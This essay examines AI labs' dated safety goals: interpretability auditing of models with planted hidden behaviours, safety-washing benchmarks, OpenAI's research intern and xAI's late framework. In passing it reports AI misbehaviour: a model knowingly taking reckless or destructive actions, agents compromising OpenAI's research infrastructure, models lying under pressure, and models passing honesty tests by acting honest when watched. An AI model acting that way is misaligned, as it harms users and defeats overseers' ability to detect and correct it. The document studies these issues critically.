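The scores also depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour. Across tools, success averaged 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, and the best tool reached 86.6% on the easiest. A lab with a deadline could therefore test on the easy models and truthfully report that it detects most problems. Sheshadri and colleagues warn against this because nobody knows which of their models most resembles a future frontier model. They suspect that all of their models may be easier to audit than one in which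 bad behaviour emerges more diffusely during training.

Their own work also had a small version of the proxy problem. Full tests with the investigator were slow, so they developed tools by checking whether the output contained useful clues about the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well on this quick check did not help the investigator find anything, because it ignored them, got lost in irrelevant output, or saw the right clue and drew the wrong conclusion.

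### Problems that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer*, tested interpretability tools on behaviour that arose naturally. They collected 30 responses to each prompt from a model and had another AI flag anything unexpected, such as a coding error or a strange choice in a short story. They then edited the prompt and measured whether the behaviour became more or less common. For example, if misleading names in some code had caused a mistake, replacing them should have made the mistake rarer.

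An AI predictor then read the original exchange and estimated whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also use one of three tools that read the model's internal activity. Karvonen and colleagues chose these tools because each had helped in earlier auditing games, but none improved the predictions. This held for two target models and three families of predictor, and after the researchers had tried to make the tools more useful.

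The reason seems to be that the tools mostly showed what a reader could already see. They might indicate that a model was thinking about a misleading name and random numbers, but they almost never showed that the name had caused the mistake. They sometimes gave the predictor the right idea, but they misled it in other cases, which offset the gains.

This resembles the invented example, in which a detector did well on planted problems and poorly on the rest, but the comparison is imperfect. In an auditing game, investigators search for an unknown flaw. Karvonen and colleagues told the predictor what the behaviour was and asked what had caused it, and a tool could be good at searching but bad at explaining. Most of the behaviours were also simple, and a more sophisticated one, such as writing code to fool a grader, might leave clearer traces inside the model. Karvonen and colleagues accept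 this but don't find it encouraging that the tools failed on the cases that were easiest to check.

Three of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the fourth did the work in its fellowship programme. They published in August 2026, a few months before the earlier reading of Amodei's deadline. People who mainly wanted to declare success would have had little reason to run or publish this test, so the deadline does not seem to have stopped Anthropic's researchers from looking for bad news.

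### Where the goal stands

Interpretability has become a normal part of how Anthropic checks its models. In October, Anthropic reported that all its recent system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, include evidence from interpretability. The system card for Claude Mythos 5, for instance, covers occasions when the model took reckless or destructive actions to help a user. Anthropic wrote that its analyses showed the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Few people could have supported such a claim in April 2025, when Anthropic had only begun to use interpretability to diagnose problems.

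But the number of system cards that include interpretability is itself a proxy. Karvonen and colleagues note that most of the case studies in these cards don't compare the tools with just reading the exchange, so readers generally can't tell how much the tools added. They also think that claims based on these tools about why a model acted should count only as suggestive evidence.

Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 combined interpretability with simulated scenarios, monitoring of trial use and outside testing, according to METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's risk report on that model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates it "very unlikely" that severe, pervasive misalignment is present but unnoticed. It bases that rating on several arguments combined, and claims only "unlikely" from the alignment assessment alone. Even the weaker claim is open to dispute.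 The commentary *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* praises the card's honesty about its limits but finds some verdicts more confident than the methods warrant, partly because AI models from the same family do much of the evaluating.

In October, Anthropic told potential investors that its monitoring may miss subtle or diffuse misbehaviour, according to IBTimes UK. Companies list every risk they can think of in documents for investors, and monitoring includes far more than interpretability. Still, a detector trained on planted flaws would be most likely to miss this kind of misbehaviour.

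Anthropic has never put the 2027 goal on its Roadmap, so its promise to report on each Roadmap goal doesn't cover it. The closest it came was in the alignment goal due on 1 October 2026, where it said that its assessments would "incorporate findings from our interpretability research". Incorporating findings is a much lower bar than detecting most problems. Anthropic retired that goal in October, and no goal about interpretability has replaced it.

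The interpretability goal remains open. Anthropic could claim to have met it on the easier test models with help from other methods. But if the goal is for interpretability alone to find most problems in a real model, the published evidence is far from sufficient.

### Which goals survived on the Roadmap

The Roadmap offers some support for the idea that dated goals favour what people can count. Anthropic finished the jailbreak goal, which centred on a simple comparison, ahead of schedule. The alignment goal had no such comparison and is no longer among the goals. Anthropic can meet the five current goals by completing items on a list, getting a system to work or publishing a document, without establishing that a model is aligned.

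Even the successful goal used a proxy. Anthropic wanted to stay ahead of state-sponsored attackers with large teams, and its test was to outdo the participants in its bug bounty. Outdoing them is real progress, but the automated system may have weaknesses that only a government's team would exploit.

Anthropic may also have retired the alignment goal because it saw the danger, and dropping a poor measure is better than chasing it. It had already considered this problem in an earlier risk report, where it argued that its alignment findings carried little "Goodhart's Law risk", meaning the risk that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. The work may have continued even after Anthropic removed the goal from the Roadmap.

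### Can interpretability ever be that reliable?

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued soon after Amodei's essay that interpretability was unlikely to detect deception with high reliability. He was writing in a personal capacity. He had once believed the opposite, reasoning that a deceptive AI can say whatever its makers want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes, so researchers should study those processes.

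Nanda objects that people who make this argument hold interpretability to a lower standard than its rivals. They are right that a clever model can fool tests of its behaviour, but the tools for reading its internals also have deep flaws. Models pack many concepts into the same units, which researchers call superposition, and the methods for separating them introduce errors. Even a model that wasn't trying to hide anything would therefore be hard to read with confidence.

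By Amodei's figures, Anthropic had found more than 30 million features, or recognizable concepts, in a medium-sized model. He thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, so the 30 million would be about 3% of the total at best. Features are also easy to count, and the count is easy to increase. In *AuditBench*, the tool that sorts a model's activity into features helped little with any group of models.

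Nanda used "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, though he wasn't sure of the right definition. If "reliably" in Amodei's goal means catching 70% of problems with few false alarms, Nanda's argument doesn't rule it out. But he thinks the goal is out of reach without a major breakthrough if it means that a lab could safely release a very powerful model because a scan found no problems. He says large numbers of AI researchers might produce such a breakthrough, but he doesn't feel able to predict that.

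Nanda would still fund interpretability research. He wants labs to combine many imperfect methods, because interpretability may catch a problem that behavioural tests miss, and a deceptive model would have to fool every method. Google DeepMind had already lowered the priority of sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding features.

Anthropic's interpretability team has also turned to more modest aims. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that over the past year the team had moved away from its long-term project of fully understanding how models work. It now gives more attention to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't reveal in its written reasoning and finding the causes of misbehaviour after it happens.

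Lindsey's reasons suggest that this shift was a response to problems with current models, though a sceptic might see a team under deadline pressure giving up deep understanding for quick results. Claude and other models have misbehaved in real incidents, and researchers need to explain why. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may become a less reliable check. This work brings the team closer to real, unplanned problems. But the "MRI for AI" that Amodei hoped to have in five to ten years may depend on the slower research that now gets less attention.

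### Did the goal help anyway?

Defenders of the goal can say that a flawed target is better than neglecting interpretability. Amodei thought it got too little attention compared with new models. In the essay he urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to spend more on it, invited neuroscientists to join the field and advertised jobs on his own team. A date made the message more urgent and easier for reporters to put in a headline.

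Measuring a proxy can also expose failure. Sheshadri and colleagues found that making a model more honest made it harder to investigate, which they could discover only because they used test models and knew what each one was hiding. Without test models, researchers might have gone on believing that more honesty would help.

The evidence that the date itself drew people in is much weaker. Strad, a recent graduate working in tech, called the essay "very persuasive and informative" and recommended it to others. But Strad's renewed interest in the field came from watching a discussion among Anthropic's interpretability researchers, and the post about the essay doesn't mention 2027.

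## Can a dated goal be safety-washing?

A dated goal can be safety-washing if it makes a company or its work look safer than it is. A date for solving alignment can suggest that safety will be ready in time, which makes it look acceptable to keep building more capable models. A company can also give a safety rationale for a dated goal that mainly makes its models more capable. OpenAI's four-year alignment goal is the main example of a reassuring date, and its plan to automate AI research is the best test case for capability work presented as safety work.

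### Where the term came from

The word "safety-washing" comes from greenwashing, which is when companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. Scholl (2022) proposed it in *Safetywashing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, to describe people misleadingly presenting their projects as good for alignment. His example of greenwashing was the oil company Chevron, which reportedly spent little on a two-acre butterfly preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it. He thought something similar was starting in AI, where a company had recently launched to train AI to operate every kind of software and called this the "safest path to general intelligence".

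Scholl probably didn't invent the word, since a commenter remembered hearing it often in AI ethics circles in 2018. Scholl also thought greenwashing often does some good. Hotel signs asking guests to reuse towels save water, and some of the people who put them up sincerely care. A dated goal could likewise be useful, and the people who set it could be sincere, while still giving the public too optimistic an impression.

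Safety-washing may be harder to catch than greenwashing. A commenter on the forum post *Beware safety-washing* pointed out that anyone can look at a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows what the correct approach to AI safety is.

### Measuring it in 2024

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a research paper with the same title as Scholl's post, presents a way to measure part of the problem. It tests whether AI models do better on standard safety tests (benchmarks) simply because they are more capable in general. If so, a company could train a bigger model and announce its higher safety scores as progress without doing any safety research.

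Ren and colleagues first tested 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, including mathematics problems and medical questions. They then used a statistical technique called principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of these scores on which the models differed most. That combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capabilities score. They ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed, where 100% means the same order, 0% means no relation, and −100% means the reverse order. They did the same with each model's training compute, where they could estimate it.

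| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Agreement with capabilities | Agreement with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about long texts, used in research on supervising AI | QuALITY | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| Knowing everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | 61.5% |
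| Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% | −91.1% |

Higher scores mean safer behaviour on every benchmark in the table. The general-ability benchmarks agreed with each other by 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark near that level added little to an ordinary capability test. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability.

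A high figure means that larger models will probably improve on the property anyway, so a better score is weak evidence that anyone has worked on safety. The property may still be important. Ren and colleagues also took the results to show that scalable oversight, one of the Superalignment team's main lines of research, was often capability work under another name. That conclusion is too strong, because the figure for QuALITY shows how well models answer its questions, while oversight researchers can use the same questions to test whether a weak supervisor reaches the right answer with a stronger model's help.

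The models in the 2024 study are now old, but later work supports its main point. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures accuracy, or whether a model's beliefs are true, separately from honesty, or whether it says what it believes. The test first pressures a model to make a false statement, then asks about the same fact neutrally to learn what the model believes. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (a correlation of 87.3%), while honesty tended to fall (−59.9%). A company that reported accuracy as honesty would therefore have shown improvement while its models tended to lie more.

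The choice of metric can matter as much as the test. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether records of AI agents' actions are unsafe. The official score correlated strongly with general knowledge (0.76), but the share of harmless records that models correctly recognized correlated only weakly with it (0.16). *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) reports that AI labs still often present safety benchmarks as signs of progress when they release models.

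Ren and colleagues suggested that companies engage in safety-washing partly for public relations, especially under pressure from the public or regulators. They also described "safety by association", where people treat research as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it. Both could happen with a dated goal, which a company can announce before there is any research to examine.

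### A date that makes scaling look safe

In July 2023 OpenAI said that superintelligence could arrive "this decade" and that it aimed to solve alignment in four years. "This decade" includes the years before July 2027, and OpenAI did not say that it would delay building superintelligence until the alignment work was finished. But someone who read the two statements together could easily conclude that the solution would come first.

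Within weeks, Shapira, a technology entrepreneur, objected in The Information that OpenAI should pause instead of trying to harness AI. A deadline weakens the case for pausing because it suggests the company can do the dangerous work and the protective work at the same time. It also lets the company answer each new worry by pointing to the team already working on the problem.

OpenAI partly answered this objection in its announcement. It said that it might not reach the goal, that a solution would have to convince other researchers, and that managing the risks would also require new governance institutions. These caveats are a good defence against the charge that it promised success but a weaker one against Shapira, because OpenAI did not say what it would stop doing if it failed.

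OpenAI has since slowed some training, though in response to an incident, not a research deadline. In July 2026 it discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it further restricted its new Astra model because of evidence that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities.

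Restricting one model did not free much compute. According to OpenAI, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models in the workloads it analysed fell by 59.2% the week after the restriction, but increases for other models offset about 85% of that decline. Some of the new work may have been safer than the work it replaced. Still, if an explicit restriction mostly moved training to other models, a date for finishing safety research is unlikely to slow training by itself.

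### Is automating AI research a safety goal?

On 28 October 2025, the same day it announced its new corporate structure, OpenAI announced dates for an automated research intern (September 2026) and an automated AI researcher (March 2028). Altman wrote that "we may totally fail at this goal" but thought it was in the public interest to be open about it. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, he promised to share setbacks as well as progress. *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research* records that OpenAI called these internal dates on the livestream and warned that "we may be completely wrong about them".

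In its presentation, OpenAI described five layers of safety, from what a model fundamentally cares about to the protections around it. It called value alignment, the innermost layer, the most important long-term safety question for superintelligence. Altman's written summary set dated goals for the intern and the researcher, but not for any of the five safety layers.

By September 2026 OpenAI was putting more emphasis on the link between automated research and alignment. It said it wanted an automated researcher to advance both alignment and deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, and that it was pursuing the work "in part because automated research could help us solve alignment". This could well be true, since an AI system that can run experiments on new models can also run experiments on how to control them.

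Faster research may not make people safer. Suppose alignment needs four more years of work and a dangerous system is five years away. If AI doubles the speed of both, alignment takes two years and the dangerous system arrives in two and a half, so the margin shrinks from a year to six months. If AI speeds up only the alignment work, the margin grows to three years. The safety benefit therefore depends on how much of the automated research goes to alignment.

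OpenAI did not publish that share. It reported that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of AI agents' work a day, and that agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. It sorted the agents' output into activities such as designing, building and analysing, but did not separate alignment from capability research. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out, the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The figure also can't show whether the work made models safer.

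### How OpenAI judged the intern goal

OpenAI relied on its own measurements when it declared the intern goal met on 6 September 2026. Its definition of an intern required only that a system handle clearly specified tasks under human direction, including some that would take a person several days. The previous autumn, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Pachocki had said the near-term goal was to prove that the intern could handle complete packages of work and reliably propose follow-on experiments. The September definition does not mention proposing experiments.

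That may be a smaller change than it looks, because the earlier description is a journalist's paraphrase of a livestream. But OpenAI gave outsiders no precise test to hold it to, so it could choose its standard after seeing what its agents could do.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at researchers' requests, and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Over the previous six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That figure excludes failed tasks, so if agents attempted 100 such tasks, succeeded at 60, and had help with 33 of those, they would have completed only 27 on their own.

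Needing help is compatible with OpenAI's definition, since human interns need help too. But the definition also includes tasks lasting a few days, and OpenAI did not state an intervention rate for tasks longer than eight hours in its discussion of the results. It did say that agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex. The figures support the claim that the agents were useful, but they don't show how often the agents could finish several days of work without human intervention.

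OpenAI used the announcement to warn people as well as reassure them. It said it did not know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI, and could not assume that safety research would keep pace. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that Pachocki published a separate essay at about the same time, calling for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. The timing was also awkward, because OpenAI had acknowledged another case of misaligned AI behaviour only the day before (Engadget, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*).

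Calling the intern goal safety-washing would be mostly unfair, because OpenAI announced it as a research milestone and was frank about the dangers. The claim that automated research will help solve alignment is more open to the charge. OpenAI could have met the intern goal without any progress on alignment, and it published no measurement that would show whether the agents were helping.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

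Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody holds the speaker to it. Cheap talk can still be true and useful. A friend who says where to meet has no reason to lie, because both people want to end up in the same place. Cheap talk becomes unreliable when the speaker gains from being believed whether or not the statement is true, as a lab does when it tells recruits, customers and governments that it takes safety seriously.

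A costly signal is an action that requires giving up more than someone who was only pretending would accept. For example, a lab that hands a large share of its chips to alignment researchers gives up products it could have built with those chips. A lab will accept that loss if it cares about alignment, but not if it wants only publicity.

A public date can be a credible signal that a lab is serious if missing it hurts enough. Suppose any lab gains 10 points, in recruits and goodwill, by announcing a date, and loses 15 if it is caught missing it. A serious lab has a 50% chance of missing, and a lab that has put nobody on the problem has a 90% chance. If people notice every miss, the expected loss from missing is 7.5 points for the serious lab and 13.5 for the other. Only the serious lab gains overall by announcing, so the public can treat an announced date as evidence that a lab is working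 on the problem.

If people notice only half of the misses, the expected losses fall to 3.75 and 6.75. Both labs now gain by announcing, and the date tells the public nothing about which is which. In general, a date separates the two labs only if

*p*ₛ × *q* × *L* < *B* < *p*ₑ × *q* × *L*

where *B* is the benefit of announcing, *L* is the cost of being caught, *q* is the chance that people notice a miss, and *p*ₛ and *p*ₑ are the chances that the serious lab and the empty one will miss.

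A harsher penalty can also keep a serious lab from announcing a date. If the research is so hard that even this lab has an 80% chance of missing, it expects to lose 12 points by announcing when every miss is noticed. A caveat such as Altman's "we may totally fail" makes a date more honest, but it also makes a miss less embarrassing, so the date is a weaker signal.

AI companies have gone back on other safety promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (July 2026) reported that reviewers for a safety index by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Anthropic still ranked first on the index, with a C+. These reversals show that the consequences of breaking such a promise were not serious enough to make the companies keep it, though they don't prove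 that the companies were insincere when they made the promises.

### Signs of a serious date

Resources are the best early sign of whether a dated goal is serious because they are visible, at least inside the company, long before the date arrives. OpenAI said its automated research systems would run on hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and it outlined a computing build-out projected to cost about $1.4 trillion. Few people would doubt that it means to automate AI research. But it named no comparable resources for using those systems on alignment, so its date means little as a safety goal, even though it is a serious capability goal.

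Promised resources are a weaker sign of commitment than delivered ones. The Superalignment team, for example, never received most of the compute it was promised. Staff numbers can help, though companies rarely define who counts. In the opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) suggested that everyone working on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. This was a rough estimate, and a company could easily improve its own figure by giving existing staff new job titles.

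It also helps if someone outside the company judges whether it met the goal. OpenAI graded its own intern, much as Anthropic grades its own Roadmap. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is independent and credited OpenAI with the best risk assessment, partly because OpenAI worked with a range of external testers. But it grades companies as a whole, so a lab could earn a good mark while missing a particular goal.

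An outside grader also needs a test that a model can't pass by always giving the same answer. On R-Judge, about 53% of the records are unsafe. Wang and colleagues calculated that a model answering "unsafe" every time would score 0.690 on the official scale, higher than five of the 21 real models they tested, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. A lab with a deadline on that benchmark could therefore hit a respectable target with a model that can't tell them apart.

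Finally, a miss has to look different from a success. OpenAI's researchers were already using agents every day by the summer of 2026, and its definition of an intern allowed for human direction, so it is hard to see what would have forced the company to announce a failure that September. Its figure for how often people had to step in comes closer to a measure that could show failure, because a later figure could be worse. The test for the researcher due in 2028 is still open to dispute. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reports that Altman said OpenAI would "define what that means" instead of trying to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. That is sensible if OpenAI publishes the definition well before the date, but much less useful if it waits until it declares success.

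### Is silence worse?

Defenders of public dates can reply that most of these complaints are possible only because OpenAI announced its dates. The company already had internal dates for the intern and the researcher. If it had kept them private, it would presumably have pursued the same goals, and the public would have had less warning and nothing to compare with the results.

OpenAI says people need to understand how AI is speeding up research inside the labs to have a meaningful say in how the technology develops. It also thinks companies should be required to report publicly on their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Voluntary openness exposes mainly the labs that choose it, so a law would help by also binding those that prefer silence.

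A similar dispute followed Scholl's post in 2022. Dan Hendrycks, who later contributed the idea for the 2024 benchmark study, recommended a questionnaire asking researchers to explain how their work reduced the risk of a catastrophe that could end humanity. One commenter expected people to treat it as a formality and feared it would increase safety-washing, because researchers with nothing to say about safety would have to say something. A colleague of Hendrycks replied that researchers would make the same claims anyway, in conversation and to funders, and that written answers would at least give critics something specific to challenge.

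That reply works well for OpenAI's automation dates. Governments learn from them that the company is trying to build something powerful by a particular time, and this warning is useful even if the date is wrong. The drawback is that rivals may speed up when they learn how soon OpenAI hopes to succeed.

An announced date is harder to defend when it is the date by which a company hopes to have solved safety. If lawmakers believe alignment will be finished by 2027, they may put off rules they would otherwise have written, and an overconfident date could leave the public worse off than no date. In 2023, OpenAI could have told the public most of what was useful without that risk by saying how many people and chips it had assigned, what it planned to try and how little it knew. Its admission in 2026 that it does not know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely gives lawmakers a better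 reason to act than its four-year target did.

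## How likely is a miss, and what does it cost?

An organization that sets a date for a research result will probably miss that date if the work has several uncertain stages. Missing it may do the organization very little harm. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, finished its safety framework three months late in 2025, and nobody has documented a penalty. Withdrawing a firm promise can do more harm, as Anthropic found in February 2026, though part of that harm fell on people who had believed the promise.

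### Why research dates tend to be too early

The planning fallacy is people's tendency to underestimate how long their own work will take, even when they know that similar work has run late before. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named it in 1979. The best-known demonstration is by Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), who asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their honours theses. On average the students predicted 34 days and took 56. About 30% finished by their predicted date. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could. Those predictions averaged 49 days, and more than half of the students missed them too.

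These students were only weeks from finishing a kind of project that many others had finished. According to Buehler and colleagues, people make such forecasts by imagining the steps of their plan and neglect how long their earlier projects took. If they remember an old delay, they blame it on bad luck that they don't expect to recur. A researcher can't predict which experiment will fail or which colleague will leave, but some such setback nearly always happens over a year.

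Plans with several stages are more likely to miss their deadlines. Suppose a project has three stages, each of which must finish before the next can start, and each has a 70% chance of being on time. The chance that all three are on time is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. A team that is fairly confident about every stage should therefore expect to miss the final date about two times in three. To have a 70% chance of meeting it, the team would need about an 89% chance of finishing each stage on time.

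This calculation assumes that the delays are unrelated and that the schedule has no slack. If a single chip shortage would delay all three stages, they will tend to be late together or on time together, and the chance that the whole project finishes on time is between 34% and 70%. Spare weeks between stages also raise that chance.

Leike's schedule for OpenAI's Superalignment team, with its targets for mid-2025, mid-2026 and mid-2027, was a chain of this kind. With invented odds of 70% for each of the first two stages and 20% for the last, which he admitted nobody knew how to do, the whole plan would have had about a 10% chance. Even if the last stage were certain to succeed, the total would be only 49%.

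Public dates have a further bias because a lab that wants recruits and attention has a reason to choose an impressive date, while a thesis student gains little by naming an early one. Shorter goals with familiar steps are more likely to be met. Anthropic says it has met most of the Roadmap goals that have come due, although it had to move one date. Labs have published too few dated research goals to calculate a reliable failure rate, and a single rate that combined a four-year scientific problem with a six-week internal report would mean little anyway.

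### Four outcomes that observers often merge

People tend to say that an organization "missed its deadline" in four quite different situations.

| Outcome | What the organization does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Late | Delivers what it announced, after the date | xAI's safety framework, 2025 |
| Dropped | Stops the work without reaching the result | OpenAI dissolving the Superalignment team three years before the date |
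| Redefined | Claims success on an easier test than the one people expected | Possibly OpenAI's research intern, since the definition it published left out proposing experiments |
| Abandoned because circumstances changed | Gives up the goal because it would no longer serve its purpose | Anthropic's explanation for ending its pause pledge, which critics dispute |

A late result shows that the forecast was poor, but the work may still be excellent. Redefining the goal is worse for outsiders than missing the deadline, because they may believe they have the original result when they don't.

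The hardest distinction is between a goal that an organization abandoned for a good reason and one that it simply dropped, because any organization can say that circumstances changed. A useful test is whether the organization would have made the same decision if it had been on schedule. A lab that stops building a tool because a rival has released a better one would probably have stopped even if its own tool were nearly ready. A lab deserves more suspicion if it decides, in the month a goal is due, that the goal was misguided. Outsiders usually can't apply this test with confidence, but they can check whether the organization explained its decision before or after the deadline.

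### xAI's missed date

Companies including xAI promised in the AI Seoul Summit's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024) to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France. On 10 February 2025, as that summit opened, xAI (2025) released an eight-page draft. The draft would apply only to future models not yet in development, and xAI had left many of the limits blank with suggestions beside them, such as "X% (e.g. 50%)" for one test of hacking knowledge. xAI wrote, "We plan to release an updated version of this policy within three months."

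That made the date 10 May. xAI repeated the sentence in another draft on 20 February, so a more generous reading of the deadline is 20 May. The word "plan" makes this a dated goal, while the promise in Seoul was a commitment, which xAI had arguably already broken. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported on 19 February that most of the sixteen signatories, including xAI, had not done everything they had promised.

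The same group noticed when the May date passed, and TechCrunch reported the miss within days. After that, the missed date drew less attention. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) advised xAI to improve its "current draft safety framework". xAI released a new flagship model, Grok 4, the same month. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, criticized the company for publishing no system card and quoted Anthropic researcher Samuel Marks, who called this "reckless". Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities but gave no results. Nolan's article doesn't mention the missed date.

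xAI finished the framework on 20 August, 102 days after 10 May. It had taken more than twice as long as planned, a larger overrun than the average thesis student's. And a framework is a policy document, which should be easier to schedule than a discovery.

The finished version was also weaker than the draft in one respect. In February xAI had suggested limits for six tests of knowledge or skill that could help with biological or cyber attacks, and said it would set the real limits in a future version. In August it set none of them, but adopted two other limits for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than one in 20 forbidden questions about biology and chemistry, and lie less than half the time on MASK, the honesty benchmark. xAI planned to add more limits but didn't say when. AI Lab Watch, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, noted that the promised three months had become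 six, but spent nearly all of its review on the framework's contents. It pointed out that a model with secret goals could pass MASK by behaving honestly whenever it suspected a test.

About a week later, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied 71.9% of the time on MASK. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was meant for coding. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, treated the release as a plain violation. (Gallagher calls the framework six months late because she counts from the date set in Seoul.)

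xAI does not appear to have lost money or a customer over the delay. On 14 July, two months after the missed date, Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) reported a contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon announced awards to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the same day, so it doesn't seem to have treated xAI differently. At the end of July, Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported that the company would join part of the European Union's voluntary code for AI developers, though its own framework was still a draft. The contract attracted criticism in September, but *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (2025), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, led with Grok's antisemitic posts and misinformation and xAI's access to government data rather than the delay.

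This fits the evidence from corporate emissions targets, where researchers found no penalty for missing them. But xAI is only one case, and it had little reputation for safety to lose. People who follow these frameworks also had bigger complaints than lateness, first about Grok 4 and then about the framework's contents.

xAI's missed deadline may have harmed the public more than it harmed the company. AI Lab Watch says Grok 4 had no meaningful safeguards when it came out in July, by which time xAI should have finished its policy. Meeting the deadline might not have helped, since the draft excluded models already in development in February.

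A legal deadline seems to have worked better. In September 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires the largest AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them. xAI dated the next version of its framework 30 December, just before the law took effect, and wrote that it complied. Revising an existing document is easier than writing the first one, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Gallagher also doubts that the law's maximum fine of $1 million per violation deters companies of this size.

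### What Anthropic withdrew

The dispute over Anthropic's responsible scaling policy provides the fullest record of what happens when an AI developer takes back a public promise about safety, although that promise had no date attached. In the 2023 version, Anthropic committed to stop scaling up its models, or to hold back new ones, if its safety procedures fell behind. Under an exception in version 2, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent ones. It would then admit the overall level of risk and press the US government for regulation. Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause in version 3.0.

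Some critics thought Anthropic was right to drop the pledge. One was Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and is among the company's sharpest critics. He thought the old policy was unworkable, but also that Anthropic should never have published it and should answer for breaking its word. thezvi, who collected many of the arguments in a post on 1 April 2026, largely agreed and thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to break the old rules. The disagreement was mostly about whether Anthropic had made a promise, who had relied on it and what the company owed them.

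### The critics' case

The case that Anthropic made a promise rests partly on what its employees said. When someone complained online that the policy didn't make clear when the company would pause, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger answered that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the sentence about pausing and called such criticism lazy. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast, like Odysseus, who had himself tied up so he couldn't give in to temptation.

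Critics say that some people chose to work at Anthropic, or stopped criticizing friends who did, because these assurances led them to believe the company would stop if it couldn't proceed safely. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary rules at a time when governments might have considered stricter ones. He thought the commitments might also have helped raise money, but said he couldn't confirm that.

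Some of the anger came from an earlier disappointment. Ruben Bloom recalled Anthropic employees telling him in 2022 that the company was committed to not advancing the frontier of AI capabilities. Anthropic later released some of the most capable models in the world, and defenders said it had never formally promised not to. By then, Bloom says, the scaling policy had become the new reason to trust the company.

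### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky thinks the change should be judged by whether the new policy reduces risk better than the old one. He weighs how much risk each safety measure removes against how much it hurts the business, because he expects measures that hurt a lot and achieve little to provoke a backlash. By that standard, he thinks a promise to pause unilaterally is a bad one. Some competitors close behind Anthropic would treat a pause as an opportunity, and he expects that Anthropic would look deluded in the present political climate. He can imagine circumstances in which a pause would be right, but has very little confidence that anyone could describe them in advance well enough to write them into a policy.

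He also denies that the change betrayed the original idea. He had always regarded the 2023 policy as a first version, and other big projects he had worked on had changed almost beyond recognition. The 2023 proposal he developed with METR suggested that companies include an escape clause in case less careful rivals rushed ahead. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, likewise said he didn't think the company was making a U-turn.

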